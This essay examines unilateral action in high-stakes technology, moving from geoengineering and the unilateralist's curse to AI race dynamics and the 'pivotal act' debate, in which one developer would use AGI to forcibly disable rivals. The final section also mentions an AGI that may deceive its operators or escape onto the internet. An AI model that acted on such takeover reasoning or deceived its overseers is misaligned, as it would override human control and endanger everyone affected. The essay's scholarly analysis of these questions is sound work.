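# Acting alone or acting together: consequentialism, cooperation and legitimacy in high-stakes technology decisions

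## What acting alone means, and what cooperation and legitimacy ask

Some technologies let one scientist, company or government change everyone else's situation without anyone's help. Philosophers disagree about whether such an actor may go ahead on its own judgment, partly because they disagree about whether the rightness of an act depends only on its results or also on the agreement of the people who will have to live with them.

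In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine a future in which any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced states could substantially cool the planet by releasing sulfate aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight. Each state considers this separately, and nineteen decide against it. The twentieth estimates that the benefits of a cooler climate outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead, and the global average temperature drops by almost one degree.

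Bostrom and colleagues assume that every state cares only about the common good, that the cooling is equally valuable whoever causes it, and that any state may overestimate or underestimate that value. The twentieth state differs from the others only in its estimate. It has still acted unilaterally, which means doing something with large effects on others without their agreement or that of a body entitled to decide for them.

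### Judging the release by its results

The obvious defence of the twentieth state is that the world will be better for what it did. Consequentialists think this is the only kind of defence an act can have, because they hold that what is right depends only on how good the results are. Act consequentialists apply this test to each act separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines a right act, on their view, as one that yields a greater balance of good over bad, counting everybody, than anything else the agent could have done on that occasion. A promise has no weight of its own on this view, so if breaking one is wrong, it is wrong because of the harm that follows.

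But nobody can see results in advance. The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of Alice, who buys a bus ticket for a runaway teenager who wants to go home; the bus crashes and the teenager dies. If actual results determine whether an act is right, Alice acted wrongly, which many people find absurd. Many consequentialists therefore judge an act by the results someone could reasonably expect. The usual measure is expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that the twentieth state estimates an 80% chance that the cooling goes well, worth +100, and a 20% chance that it wrecks rainfall and harvests, worth −200.

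> Release: 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−200) = 80 − 40 = +40
>
> Hold back: 0

So the state releases the aerosols. Zero stands for the world without the release, because the sum should capture the act's counterfactual effect, or how much it changes what would have happened otherwise. If another state had been about to release the same aerosols anyway, the +40 would shrink towards zero.

A neighbouring government might assign the same values to the same outcomes but put the chance of success at 60%. Its expected value would be 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−200) = 60 − 80 = −20, so it would hold back. The break-even point is a two-thirds chance of success. Both governments may have made their estimates carefully. Expected-value calculations should use justified probabilities rather than whatever numbers people happen to feel, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) adds that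 people with different evidence can have different justified estimates. The calculation doesn't settle whose estimate should decide an action that affects the whole planet.

Maximizing expected utility is the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), but philosophers have challenged it over unbounded values, goods that no common scale can rank, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. At least the last two objections apply to the aerosols. A government may have no sound basis for choosing between estimates of 60% and 80%, and it may consider a one-in-five chance of disaster unacceptable however favourable the average outcome.

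Few consequentialists want people to settle every choice by calculating the consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rule consequentialism gives the reasons. Information is often missing, or takes more effort to get than the decision justifies. People miscalculate, especially when they are rushed or biased. And if everyone knows that others will lie or break promises whenever they calculate that doing so is best, trust may suffer, though philosophers dispute how much. Naive consequentialism is the habit of weighing only the direct, easily seen results of an act and ignoring its effects on trust, precedent and other people's conduct. A consequentialist can reject that habit and still think that only results matter.

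Rule consequentialists go further and hold that an act is wrong if it violates a rule whose general acceptance would have the best results. If every state accepted a rule that any state may alter the climate whenever it expects a net benefit, the likely result would be many mistaken releases. The twentieth state can object that other governments' mistakes do not make its own judgment mistaken. Act consequentialists make the same objection more generally, because they find it odd to judge one act by the consequences of something else. Rule consequentialists reply that it is arrogant to suppose oneself less prone to error than other people, and that nobody should claim a permission they would refuse to everyone else.

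### Undertaking and spoiling

The twenty states are in a unilateralist situation, in which any one member of a group can bring about or block an outcome, whatever the rest think. Here, *undertaking* means releasing the aerosols, which one state can do even if the other nineteen refuse.

*Spoiling* is possible when an action needs everyone's participation, so any one party can block it. Suppose the cooling worked only if all twenty states released aerosols together, under a treaty that took effect once all of them had ratified it. If one state declined, the planet would stay as warm as it was. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which Hel, the goddess of the underworld, promised to give back the god Baldr if everything in the world would weep for him. Everything did except one giantess, so Baldr stayed in the underworld. Each permanent member of the UN Security Council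 has a similar power over most resolutions. Formally, spoiling is the reverse of the case where any state can act alone, because the most pessimistic estimate decides for everyone instead of the most optimistic.

Refusing is therefore not always the modest choice, because a state that withholds the last ratification decides for nineteen others, just as a state that releases aerosols on its own does. Either state may be sincere about the common good, and either may be wrong about it.

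A state can also act unilaterally outside a unilateralist situation. If only one state had the aircraft to do the job, there would be no group of states judging separately, and so no chance that an unusually hopeful one among them would act. But the state with the aircraft would still be imposing a new climate on everyone else without asking them.

### Four demands on the twentieth state

People who object to the release may say that the state should have cooperated. They could mean that it should have consulted the others, deferred to their judgment, kept an agreement with them, or obtained authorization. A state can meet one of these demands without meeting another.

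Consultation is the easiest to isolate, because international lawyers have written rules for it that stop short of consent. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, finished draft articles on hazardous activities whose harm may cross borders. Under these articles, a state planning such an activity must assess the risk, notify the states likely to suffer, send them the technical information, and wait up to six months for their response before it decides on authorization. If any of them asks, it must consult them in good faith about preventive measures. If the talks fail, it may go ahead, so long as it takes their interests into account. (The UN General Assembly took note of the articles, as their former special rapporteur records in Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*; that is a good deal less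 than making them a treaty.)

If the articles cover aerosols, the twentieth state could follow every step, listen to nineteen objections and still release them. The Commission deliberately withheld a veto because it feared that a state likely to suffer harm might paralyse the talks in bad faith. A veto would have prevented one state from going ahead alone, but it would also have let any neighbour block the activity.

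Deference means letting other people's judgment count against one's own, and an actor can defer in what it believes or in what it does. If the twentieth state learns of the nineteen refusals, concludes that it was probably too hopeful, and lowers its estimate of the chance of success from 80% to 70%, it has deferred slightly in belief. The expected value is still +10, so it releases. Bostrom and colleagues also describe deference in action alone, with the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". Here the state still believes that the release would do good but does not release. It can defer in this way without consulting anyone. Under one norm they propose, a state acts only if it judges that a majority of the states able to act would vote in favour, which requires only a good guess about what the others think.

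Whether the state has kept an agreement depends on what it promised. The original story contains no treaty, so the twentieth state breaks none, however many governments it overrides. If all twenty had promised to abide by a majority vote, the same release would be a breach, even after years of consultation. A commitment is a promise, rule or settled policy that an actor keeps even when breaking it looks better in the case at hand. It binds a state even when that state is sure the others are wrong, whereas a state that defers in belief does so because they may be right.

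Bostrom and colleagues raise an awkward variant in which five nations can each carry out a climate project. Four agree to hold a vote and accept the result. The fifth wants to vote but intends to proceed whatever the result. It would break no promise by doing so, because it made none. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that it may be unfair to give the fifth nation a ballot, because only the other four give up some of their freedom to decide.

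The twenty states could also keep their pact and still leave most of humanity out of the decision. Suppose they consult one another, vote eleven to nine for release, and the minority defers. Their agreement doesn't settle whether anyone authorized them. Authorization is permission from a body with the right to give it, so it raises the issue of legitimacy. Legitimacy is an actor's or institution's right to make a decision for others, which is distinct from whether the decision is correct. For example, a legitimate assembly might approve a disastrous release, and a state with no mandate might be right about the climate.

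Under the Commission's articles, the permission comes from the acting state itself, so a ministry in the twentieth state could license the release. Wallimann-Helmer (2018), in *Caution in Defining the Public for Legitimate Geoengineering Governance*, requires far more. He thinks the risks of spraying sulfates very likely extend to the whole globe and nobody can distribute them justly. In his view, their distribution can at least be legitimate if the people exposed have a fair opportunity to take part in the decision and, in many cases, also receive compensation.

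Writers disagree about who those people are and how much their refusal counts. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether a vote should include everyone the project would affect or only those able to carry it out. They note that the narrower vote may lean towards yes, since it excludes states that could have built the capacity but chose not to because they thought the project a bad idea. Wallimann-Helmer accepts that the public for decisions about sulfates is global, but has doubts about including future generations, who can neither choose their representatives nor hold them to account. Pacaol and Tumulak (2026), in *Earned Consent*, argue that a refusal loses its force when it comes from those who contributed most to the emissions behind the crisis. Gardiner and Obst (2026), in *Beware the Toll dodgers*, defend a stricter approach, the Tollgate Principles, which they argue anyone ethically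 serious about pursuing solar geoengineering must meet.

### Why some technologies make the question sharp

The same structure appears when very little is at stake. In another example from Bostrom and colleagues, a sports team plans a surprise party for its coach, but one player tells the coach beforehand, thinking it would be more fun that way. The player acts alone against the group's wishes and spoils the party.

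The aerosols affect people who have no connection with the actor and no way to opt out. Gene drives, which pass an altered gene to nearly all of an organism's offspring instead of half, have a similar reach because the gene can spread through a population. They might leave mosquitoes unable to carry malaria, or they might damage genetic diversity. Scientists disagree about how useful and how dangerous gene drives are. This uncertainty matters because states that all wanted the common good would have much less to disagree about if everybody knew what a release would do.

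Some steps are also hard to take back. Bostrom and colleagues imagine vaccine researchers who accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think publication is too dangerous, but one mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon become common knowledge, which no later vote can reverse. The problem is milder when people can undo a step, but undoing it wastes resources, they may notice the damage late, and opponents may work against each other, with one state cooling the planet while another tries to warm it. Compensation helps only so far, since Wallimann-Helmer notes that money alone cannot make up for a lost quality of life or damage to cultural heritage. Delay can also do permanent harm. If the planet is warming dangerously, waiting six months for replies will hurt people too.

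Acting alone means needing the cooperation of only a few people. A dam or a railway needs lenders, workers, permits and usually votes, and each gives somebody a chance to refuse. A technology that one laboratory or one government can use by itself removes most of those chances. When several actors can each use it alone, it becomes more likely that at least one will misjudge it badly enough to go ahead. Bostrom and colleagues call this tendency the unilateralist's curse.

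### Four positions on the choice

Defenders of acting alone hold that the twentieth state may release the aerosols, and perhaps must, if its best estimate of all the effects shows a large enough expected benefit. Consequentialists who fear error favor the principle of conformity, under which every state in a unilateralist situation becomes less ready to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. Consequentialists who value trust and joint action want the state to keep its commitments and choose as one member of a group, because they expect better results from reliable partners than from actors who reopen every question for themselves. Those who put legitimacy first hold that the people who would live under the altered climate have a right to a say in the decision, even if the twentieth state's estimate is correct.

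## The case for acting alone when the expected benefit is large

The twentieth state defended its release by pointing to the good it expected to do. Any actor with enough power and a favourable estimate can use the same defence. In the terms of those who accept it, the argument goes like this:

1. Expected results are what count.
2. The stakes are very large, so even a small improvement in the odds outweighs the ordinary costs of acting without agreement.
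3. Agreement will not arrive in time. Negotiations are slow, one party can block them, and people with money or power at stake can capture the body that decides.
4. Refraining is also a choice, and its results count as much as those of acting.
5. On the actor's best estimate, acting alone has better expected results than refraining or waiting for the others.

So the actor should act alone. A careful defender includes lost trust and bad precedents in the fifth premise, so the argument doesn't have to be naive.

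The importance of estimating an act's effects accurately is easy to underrate. It grows with the stakes, but larger stakes don't make the estimate any easier to get. Suppose an act lowers the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. With about eight billion people alive, it saves 80 million lives in expectation, which makes a broken promise or an angry ally look trivial. But if the actor is wrong and the act raises the risk by a point, the expected loss is also 80 million lives.

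People who use the argument rely on different premises. Those who want advanced AI to arrive sooner rely mostly on premise 4, because people are dying of diseases that AI might cure. A careful company that joins a race to build AI relies on premise 3, because it doubts that everyone will agree to stop. Premise 3 also supports the proposal that one AI developer should stop all the others. The twentieth state's case depends almost entirely on whether its own estimate in premise 5 is reliable.

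### The cost of holding back

In one online debate, a defender of faster AI compares regulators who delay a cure to someone who stops an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head. An opponent replies that slowing AI is more like a scientist retiring a year before finding a cure, which harms nobody. The defender doesn't see why the distinction matters when the patient dies either way, and a consequentialist would agree. But the defender admits that the case for speed depends largely on AI risk being low.

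In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that the case can hold even when the risk is high. A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive, of whom about 170,000 die every day, and compares them to a patient with severe heart disease who might die in surgery but will soon die without it. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. Launching superintelligence kills everyone at once with probability x. Otherwise, it leads to medicine that keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

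> Never launch: 40 years
>
> Launch now: (1 − x) × 1,400 years
>
> Launching gives the longer expected life if x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%

Most of this tolerance for risk comes from the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

The 97% figure also compares launching now with never launching, and it might be better to wait while researchers make the technology safer. Bostrom's next model allows for this. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate today (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). Let p₀ be the risk of catastrophe if the launch happens today, and r the continuous rate at which safety work reduces that risk. The best waiting time is then:

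> t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

Waiting removes some of the risk of catastrophe, but about one person in forty dies each year before the benefits arrive. These two effects balance when the remaining risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). Suppose the risk starts at 50% and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year, so that r is about 0.105. The best wait is then a little over nine years, and the launch still has roughly a 19% chance of killing everyone. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait is about eight months.

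Long waits are best only when the starting risk is very high and safety work progresses at a moderate pace, because fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress means that waiting reduces the risk little. In a more detailed version of the model, safety research speeds up sharply once researchers have a working artificial general intelligence (AGI) to study, meaning an AI system about as capable as people across most intellectual work. Bostrom therefore tentatively advises reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it fully, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

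But everyone has to share one launch date, and the best date differs from person to person. Bostrom notes that those who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than those who are healthy and comfortable. His formula implies that, with a starting risk of 50% and the same rate of safety progress, someone who expects to live five more years does best with an immediate launch, while someone who expects to live sixty more does best to wait almost thirteen years.

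The paper doesn't say who may choose that date. Bostrom writes that nobody has full control over the timing, leaves wider questions of "who and how" outside his scope, and denies that the analysis alone supports any particular policy. Commenting on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that the surgery comparison leaves the decision to a utilitarian planner and ignores what the patient wants. Bostrom replied that patients presumably make the final decision and can still use an analysis of the trade-offs. He thinks one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who ought to make it, and that the processes that decide it probably won't be the most legitimate ones anyway. This is a reasonable defence of the paper, but it also means no company can cite the paper as permission to launch.

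Other commenters attacked the assumptions. One argued that if earlier generations had counted only themselves, they would have gambled humanity's whole future on slim chances of immortality. Bostrom answered that the view was worth working out because it might be one part of a more plausible view, but that he wasn't claiming it was right all things considered. Another commenter pointed out that the comparison includes no outcome worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. Adding one would lower the acceptable risk in the model.

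Bostrom also gives reasons to doubt that a collective pause would go well, which supports premise 3. A pause might come too early and discredit later ones. It might push the work into secret or military programmes, or create a system of enforcement that ends in tyranny. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to pause alone and use some of its lead for extra precautions. Such a pause needs no regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. It is also unilateral, but it imposes less on others than a launch does, because other developers can undo it by carrying on. However, Bostrom thinks that any lead is currently a matter of months, so there is little to use.

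### Joining a race because someone else will build it

Late in 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* why he was leaving a philanthropic funder to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. Carlsmith puts the probability that AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits, and he doesn't think its medical and economic benefits currently justify anyone taking that risk. He suspects that even a selfish person would do better if superintelligence came at least a few years later and was safer. (In Bostrom's model, a delay of that length is best for some starting risks and rates of safety progress, and an immediate launch is best for others.) The only viable justification Carlsmith sees for trying to build superintelligence is that somebody else may build it anyway.

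If a rival would otherwise build the same technology, a careful company's counterfactual effect is the difference between its version and the rival's, not the whole danger of the technology. Philosophers call this an argument from replaceability.

Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, started a long online exchange about this with posts arguing that people shouldn't keep releasing ever more capable AI when their own colleagues see a double-digit chance that it will cause human extinction. One participant answered with an example. Suppose someone at Anthropic thinks that the risk of catastrophe is 15% if Anthropic builds AGI and 30% if another company does. It is tempting to conclude that Anthropic reduces the risk by 15 percentage points when it joins the race. Another participant pointed out that Anthropic might not be first, and the one who had offered the figures agreed that the net effect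 isn't simply the difference between them. If Anthropic joins and wins half the time, the comparison is:

> Stay out: 30%
>
> Join: 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 30% = 22.5%

That is still a gain of 7.5 percentage points. If catastrophe means everyone dies, the gain would save 600 million lives in expectation, so a consequentialist might feel obliged to join.

Now suppose that another serious competitor makes every company hurry. If the race adds 7.5 points to both risks, Anthropic's rises to 22.5% and the rival's to 37.5%:

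> Join a more dangerous race: 0.5 × 22.5% + 0.5 × 37.5% = 30%

Joining the race helps only if a company's chance of winning, multiplied by the difference in risk between it and its rival, exceeds the risk that joining adds to the race. If that difference is 15 percentage points, a company with a one-in-five chance of winning could reduce the risk by only 3 points, so adding 3 points of risk to the race would cancel that benefit.

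The example's calculation is also correct only if AGI is built once. Suppose the careful company wins, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, but its rival finishes later anyway, with an independent 30% risk. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then 0.85 × 0.70, or 59.5%, compared with 70% if only the rival had built AGI. The careful company's win helps only if its head start brings the rival's risk below about 18%. The participant who gave the example didn't assume a permanent monopoly, and suggested that the first company might influence what people first use AGI for and what regulations follow. If rivals keep developing AGI, the argument depends heavily on that influence.

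### Doubts about the estimate

The 15% estimate comes from the company that wants to join, or from people who work there. If the company's true risk is 25%, the average with no race effect is 27.5%, and the gain shrinks from 7.5 points to 2.5. The people making the estimate may also have a financial stake in it. A commenter on a copy of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* on the forum LessWrong asked why Carlsmith was comfortable taking shares in Anthropic when his work might lead him to conclude that further training or deployment was unsafe. In his essay, Carlsmith acknowledges the risk of distorted incentives and says he will try to arrange his finances so that he can comfortably leave the company or see its shares lose value.

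Nobody can avoid using probabilities, since a decision to stay out also depends on some view of what rivals will do. In the exchange under Samin's posts, the main defender of joining asked only that the actor still expect to reduce the risk after allowing for bias and overconfidence. That seems the right standard. But the company applies it to itself, and a company that is overconfident about safety may well overestimate how far it has corrected for this.

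Its rivals can make the same calculation. Imagine two companies that each put their own risk at 15% and the other's at 30%, so both join the race. If they are actually equally careful, with a risk of 20% each, the risk is the same whichever one wins. If racing adds 7.5 percentage points, the world faces a 27.5% risk instead of the 20% it would have faced with one company working alone. Each company can truthfully say that the other would have gone ahead anyway. One of Samin's allies compared this to a general who says that war is inevitable and so never takes responsibility for starting one.

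Carlsmith considers a version of this objection that treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by racing, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if none of them raced. On some theories of rational choice, Anthropic should then follow the policy it wants everyone to follow, and stop. He replies that some competitors say they will race whatever anyone else does, so they would not stop if Anthropic did. This reply works if a rival really is indifferent to what others do and can build the technology, but it is a weak justification for two cautious companies that are each racing because of the other.

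The number of capable rivals was disputed. One participant in the exchange thought that AGI might arrive five to ten years later if just Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind stopped, because other developers were mostly following them or pursuing dead ends. The participant cited o1, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. Many researchers had been tinkering with similar ideas but, in the participant's view, poured resources into them only after OpenAI had shown that the method worked. Another participant thought that even individuals could be hard to replace, and doubted that someone else would have come up with GPT, the design behind OpenAI's language models, a month later if Alec Radford had not pursued it. But a machine-learning expert who had given up work on AI capabilities about ten years earlier couldn't tell how much difference quitting had made.

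Replaceability poses a problem for the company that wants to join the race. If talented people and leading companies are easy to replace, its joining speeds up the race very little, but it also adds little that others would not have supplied. If they are hard to replace, the company may do unusual good in the race, but it could also have slowed the race by staying out. The company avoids this problem only if others could replace its work building AI but not the caution it brings.

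Carlsmith thinks Anthropic may come close to this. He expects it to do safety research on the most capable models, publish evidence of dangerous behaviour, set better norms for the industry, and support sensible regulation. He judges that these benefits outweigh Anthropic's part in speeding up the race, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he warns that the comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He is also wary of counting on Anthropic to take good actions that would cripple it commercially.

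Carlsmith's own decision doesn't depend entirely on that verdict. An employee usually strengthens whatever an employer is already doing, so working for a harmful company is usually harmful. Carlsmith thinks a particular job can still do enough good to be an exception, and he believes some people working on safety at companies more harmful than Anthropic are right to be there. This reasoning allows more individual exceptions than a company's own argument does, and it has the same weakness, because each employee judges whether their own job is an exception.

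Some commenters on Samin's posts rejected the comparison. One critic argued on rule-consequentialist grounds that if several people are planning to murder Bob, you may not murder him yourself by a method slightly less likely to succeed, and that you may not build a doomsday machine just because others are building one. The defender of joining replied that a surgeon may attempt a dangerous operation on a dying patient, and that a country need not give up its nuclear weapons while its adversaries keep theirs. In such cases, disaster may come even if the actor does nothing. The critic answered that a surgeon who operates without the patient's consent does wrong even if the odds favour the operation.

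### The option of a joint halt

The 15% and 30% figures cover only two options, joining the race and leaving it to a rival. One of the critics in the exchange said that anyone who believed such figures should say so publicly and ask the US government to stop every developer worldwide, including their own company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an effective halt would reduce the risk to 5% and a failed campaign would leave it at 30%. Campaigning from outside the race would then be less risky than joining, which carries a 22.5% risk, if the campaign had more than a 30% chance of success. If joining also added 5 points to the risk of the race, that threshold would fall to 10%.

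The participant who offered the figures had mentioned government action and international agreements, but thought they might not be achievable. He or she also thought a leading AI company might be better placed to bring them about. A company can race and campaign at the same time, but it is less certain that it will campaign hard for rules that bind itself. Critics in the exchange cited the RAISE bill, a New York proposal on the safety of the most capable AI models. A representative of Anthropic warned that the bill could impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor violations and endanger smaller companies. The bill's author called this misleading, because the bill applied only to developers that spent more than $100 million on computing for their final training runs.

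Carlsmith calls a joint halt a clear solution in principle, and supports coordinated, enforceable restraint until researchers understand far better how to build superintelligence safely. He doesn't want to rely on a halt alone, because it may fail or end too soon, and because many versions only buy time for safety research that somebody still has to do. He also thinks that no private company should be in a position to impose the risk of building superintelligence on every living person, and that a wiser and better coordinated world would not let Anthropic or its competitors try. But he doesn't think this means Anthropic should shut down on its own today. He thinks there may come a time when it should drop out of the race alone and turn to advocacy or public safety research, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

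## The proposal that one AI developer should stop all the others

A careful company that builds AGI first hasn't removed the danger if a careless rival can build its own a year later. Some people who worry about AI therefore think the first company should use its AGI to stop everyone else from building one. They call this a pivotal act, although the term originally covered much more.

### What counts as a pivotal act

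Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defined "pivotal act" in 2015 on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Arbital's *Pivotal act* applies the term to actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The term is "guarded", meaning that people should resist stretching it, because researchers may be tempted to call whatever they already work on pivotal. For example, a paper on unemployed truck drivers might slightly improve the economy, which might make countries slightly less hostile and an AI arms race slightly less likely. If that were enough to make the paper pivotal, almost any useful work would qualify.

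Arbital compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck with a few aces. The aces are superintelligences, red if they turn out well and black if they turn out badly. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal, while one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal.

Under this definition, a pivotal act need not involve force or be carried out by a single company. In one of Arbital's examples, an AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies 10,000 times faster than ordinary people think, so that they can work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. This would not require attacking a rival. Arbital also lists preventing the creation of any hostile superintelligence as a possible pivotal act, and a world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies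 as a borderline case.

Most people seem to have picked up the term "pivotal act" from context, according to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a forum post whose author began hearing it only in 2020. Some used it for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades, which is too loose unless somebody has a plan for using the delay. In arguments about AI companies, it came to mean a single act by one developer that stops every other developer from building dangerous AI, which is narrower than Arbital's definition.

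### Why a small, safe act would not be enough

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, argues that whoever has AGI first will have to do something drastic. AI chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so he expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be too. If all the powerful developers held back together, they would only delay this, unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide. Building only a weak, harmless system doesn't solve the problem either, because someone else will later build a stronger one.

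Yudkowsky argues that "there are no pivotal weak acts", meaning that no modest act would be enough to stop the other developers. If one existed, he says, people could perform it today without waiting for AGI. They can't, because the other developers don't want to stop and are about as capable as those who would stop them. An AI that could overcome this resistance would have to work out things its operators couldn't, so developers couldn't rely on its being weak to keep it safe. His usual example of a sufficient act is destroying all GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. He says that he doesn't advocate this and uses it to indicate roughly how much power the task requires.

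Yudkowsky also thinks that nobody is on course to make such a powerful system safe. If he is right, a company that attempted the act with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, so his argument gives existing companies little justification for trying. He would accept an AGI that performed the act with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but such odds are acceptable only if the alternative is even worse.

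Suppose, with invented figures, that an attempt has a 10% chance of ending the danger for good, a 50% chance of killing everyone and a 40% chance of changing nothing. For someone who thinks catastrophe is 95% likely without it, the chances of survival are:

> No attempt: 5%
>
> Attempt: 10% + 0.4 × 5% = 12%

For someone who thinks catastrophe is 20% likely:

> No attempt: 80%
>
> Attempt: 10% + 0.4 × 80% = 42%

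The attempt improves the odds only if catastrophe is more than about 83% likely without it. Much of the disagreement about pivotal acts is about this default risk. One defender of Yudkowsky's position denied that a pivotal act is a desperate gamble and compared it to the particular key that opens a particular lock. That defender presumably expects a well-chosen act to have much better odds than 10%, which would lower the 83% threshold.

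### The missing premise

By 2022, the AI researcher Andrew Critch had heard dozens of people argue that the first developer should shut down the rest. Some were joking, but when he pressed them, at least a dozen said they meant it. He sets out their argument like this:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its developers align it very carefully with human values.
2. If the first group to build a safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that causes extinction.
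3. Therefore, the first group should use its AGI to put the other projects out of action by force.

Critch accepts the first premise. He would accept the second if it said that "the world", rather than "the group", allows other projects to continue. Even if somebody must stop the other projects, it doesn't follow that the first group must do it. The conclusion needs a further premise, that nobody else can or will stop them.

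He thinks this premise is false. Before a company reaches AGI, it will probably develop other capabilities that influential outsiders had thought impossible or harmless. It can demonstrate them to people who have no stake in the company, and those people can help bring in regulation. The company can supply evidence and technical help without making or enforcing every judgment itself.

This plan depends on the evidence arriving early enough and on governments responding sensibly. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, shares Critch's opposition to pivotal acts but isn't confident about either condition. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he thinks that there may be no strong consensus about the danger until AI poses a serious risk of extinction each year, and that the world may respond unproductively even then. So Critch has shown that the argument is invalid as it stands,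 but not that outsiders will stop dangerous projects in time.

Still, a company can't know years in advance that governments will fail. If it starts preparing to use force now, it has decided before governments have seen most of the evidence that they will fail.

### What the plan does before anyone carries it out

In the calculation above, the risk without an attempt is the same whether or not anyone is planning one. Critch thinks that planning one raises this risk. A company that intends to shut down its competitors needs employees who will accept a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Other organizations will notice the hostility and become reluctant to work with the company. Inside it, new employees who question the plan will look like outsiders, and colleagues will start to distrust each other. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) adds that a chief executive would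 have reason to fear employees who are willing to attack other companies for the greater good, because they might one day decide that the greater good requires turning the technology against their own employer.

If the company obtains a powerful technology, its staff will feel pressure to use it before competitors can stop them or defend themselves. Critch expects this to produce rash decisions. Competitors will also learn of the plan, for example from people who change jobs. They will fear losing all influence over the future, and perhaps fear for their physical safety, so they will race harder and take more risks.

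These costs arise whether or not the company ever gets its chance. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20%, and the company could reduce it to 10% by stopping everyone else, but has only a one-in-ten chance of being the first to build AGI. If its plan frightens competitors into taking risks that add 2 percentage points in every case, the comparison is:

> No plan: 20%
>
> Plan: 0.9 × 22% + 0.1 × 12% = 21%

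Here the act would work if the company performed it, yet the company makes the world more dangerous by planning it. A consequentialist should therefore judge the policy of preparing for a pivotal act separately from the act. (There are more general reasons why a consequentialist might value trust, but this one requires only that rivals respond to threats.)

Critch offers no measurements for these effects. His predictions about life inside the company seem the least certain, since armies and intelligence agencies employ people for hostile work and still function. The effect on rivals is easier to believe, because anyone who learns that a competitor intends to disable them has a reason to prepare. Governments would also have a reason to prepare. Christiano points out that a company powerful enough to restrict everyone's access to advanced computers could also dictate a new world order, and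 that existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. The company might sincerely intend to use its power only once, but this would be hard to prove. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how strongly governments would respond.

Critch wants humanity to be able to shut down dangerous hardware in an emergency, such as when an AI has escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible state is building AGI unsafely. He would prefer narrowly targeted methods to bombs or mass manipulation. But he opposes leaving this capability to the companies that develop AGI. Invading other people's property is frightening enough without relying on an AGI that may be deceiving its operators. A company would also be judging the safety of its competitors, and would benefit commercially from finding them unsafe.

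### A pivotal process and its critics

Critch's alternative is a pivotal process, in which many institutions each do part of the work. He imagines an "AI immune system", with a much more secure internet and a network of devices that can disable any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. One institution that built this system and imposed it on the world would be carrying out a pivotal act. A pivotal process would reach the same outcome if several companies and states separately designed the devices, made them and installed them in their own territory.

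He thinks the process is safer because it changes the world in pieces, and easier because no participant has to alarm everyone else by trying to change the whole world alone. It also doesn't require a company full of people prepared to attack their neighbours. He concedes that it would involve a great many coordination problems and doesn't claim that humanity will solve them.

In the comments on Critch's essay, Yudkowsky asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He thought many of the political routes to such a system sounded frightening. He had chosen the example of destroying all GPUs to be frank about how frightening his own proposal was, and he thought Critch's sounded gentler only because it was vague. Another commenter asked what would happen if the devices were in the United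 States and the suspected AI was in Russia or China.

Yudkowsky is right that the immune system would be coercive, because its purpose is to disable equipment whose owners want to keep it running. Dividing the work among twenty institutions doesn't change this for the owners, but it does change who can refuse beforehand. A state that installs the devices on its own territory can debate them, limit them and remove them, whereas a company that acts alone gives nobody this opportunity. However, any state that refuses leaves somewhere to build the dangerous AI. Critch can prevent this only by getting every state to agree, which lets one country spoil the whole scheme, or by coercing those that refuse.

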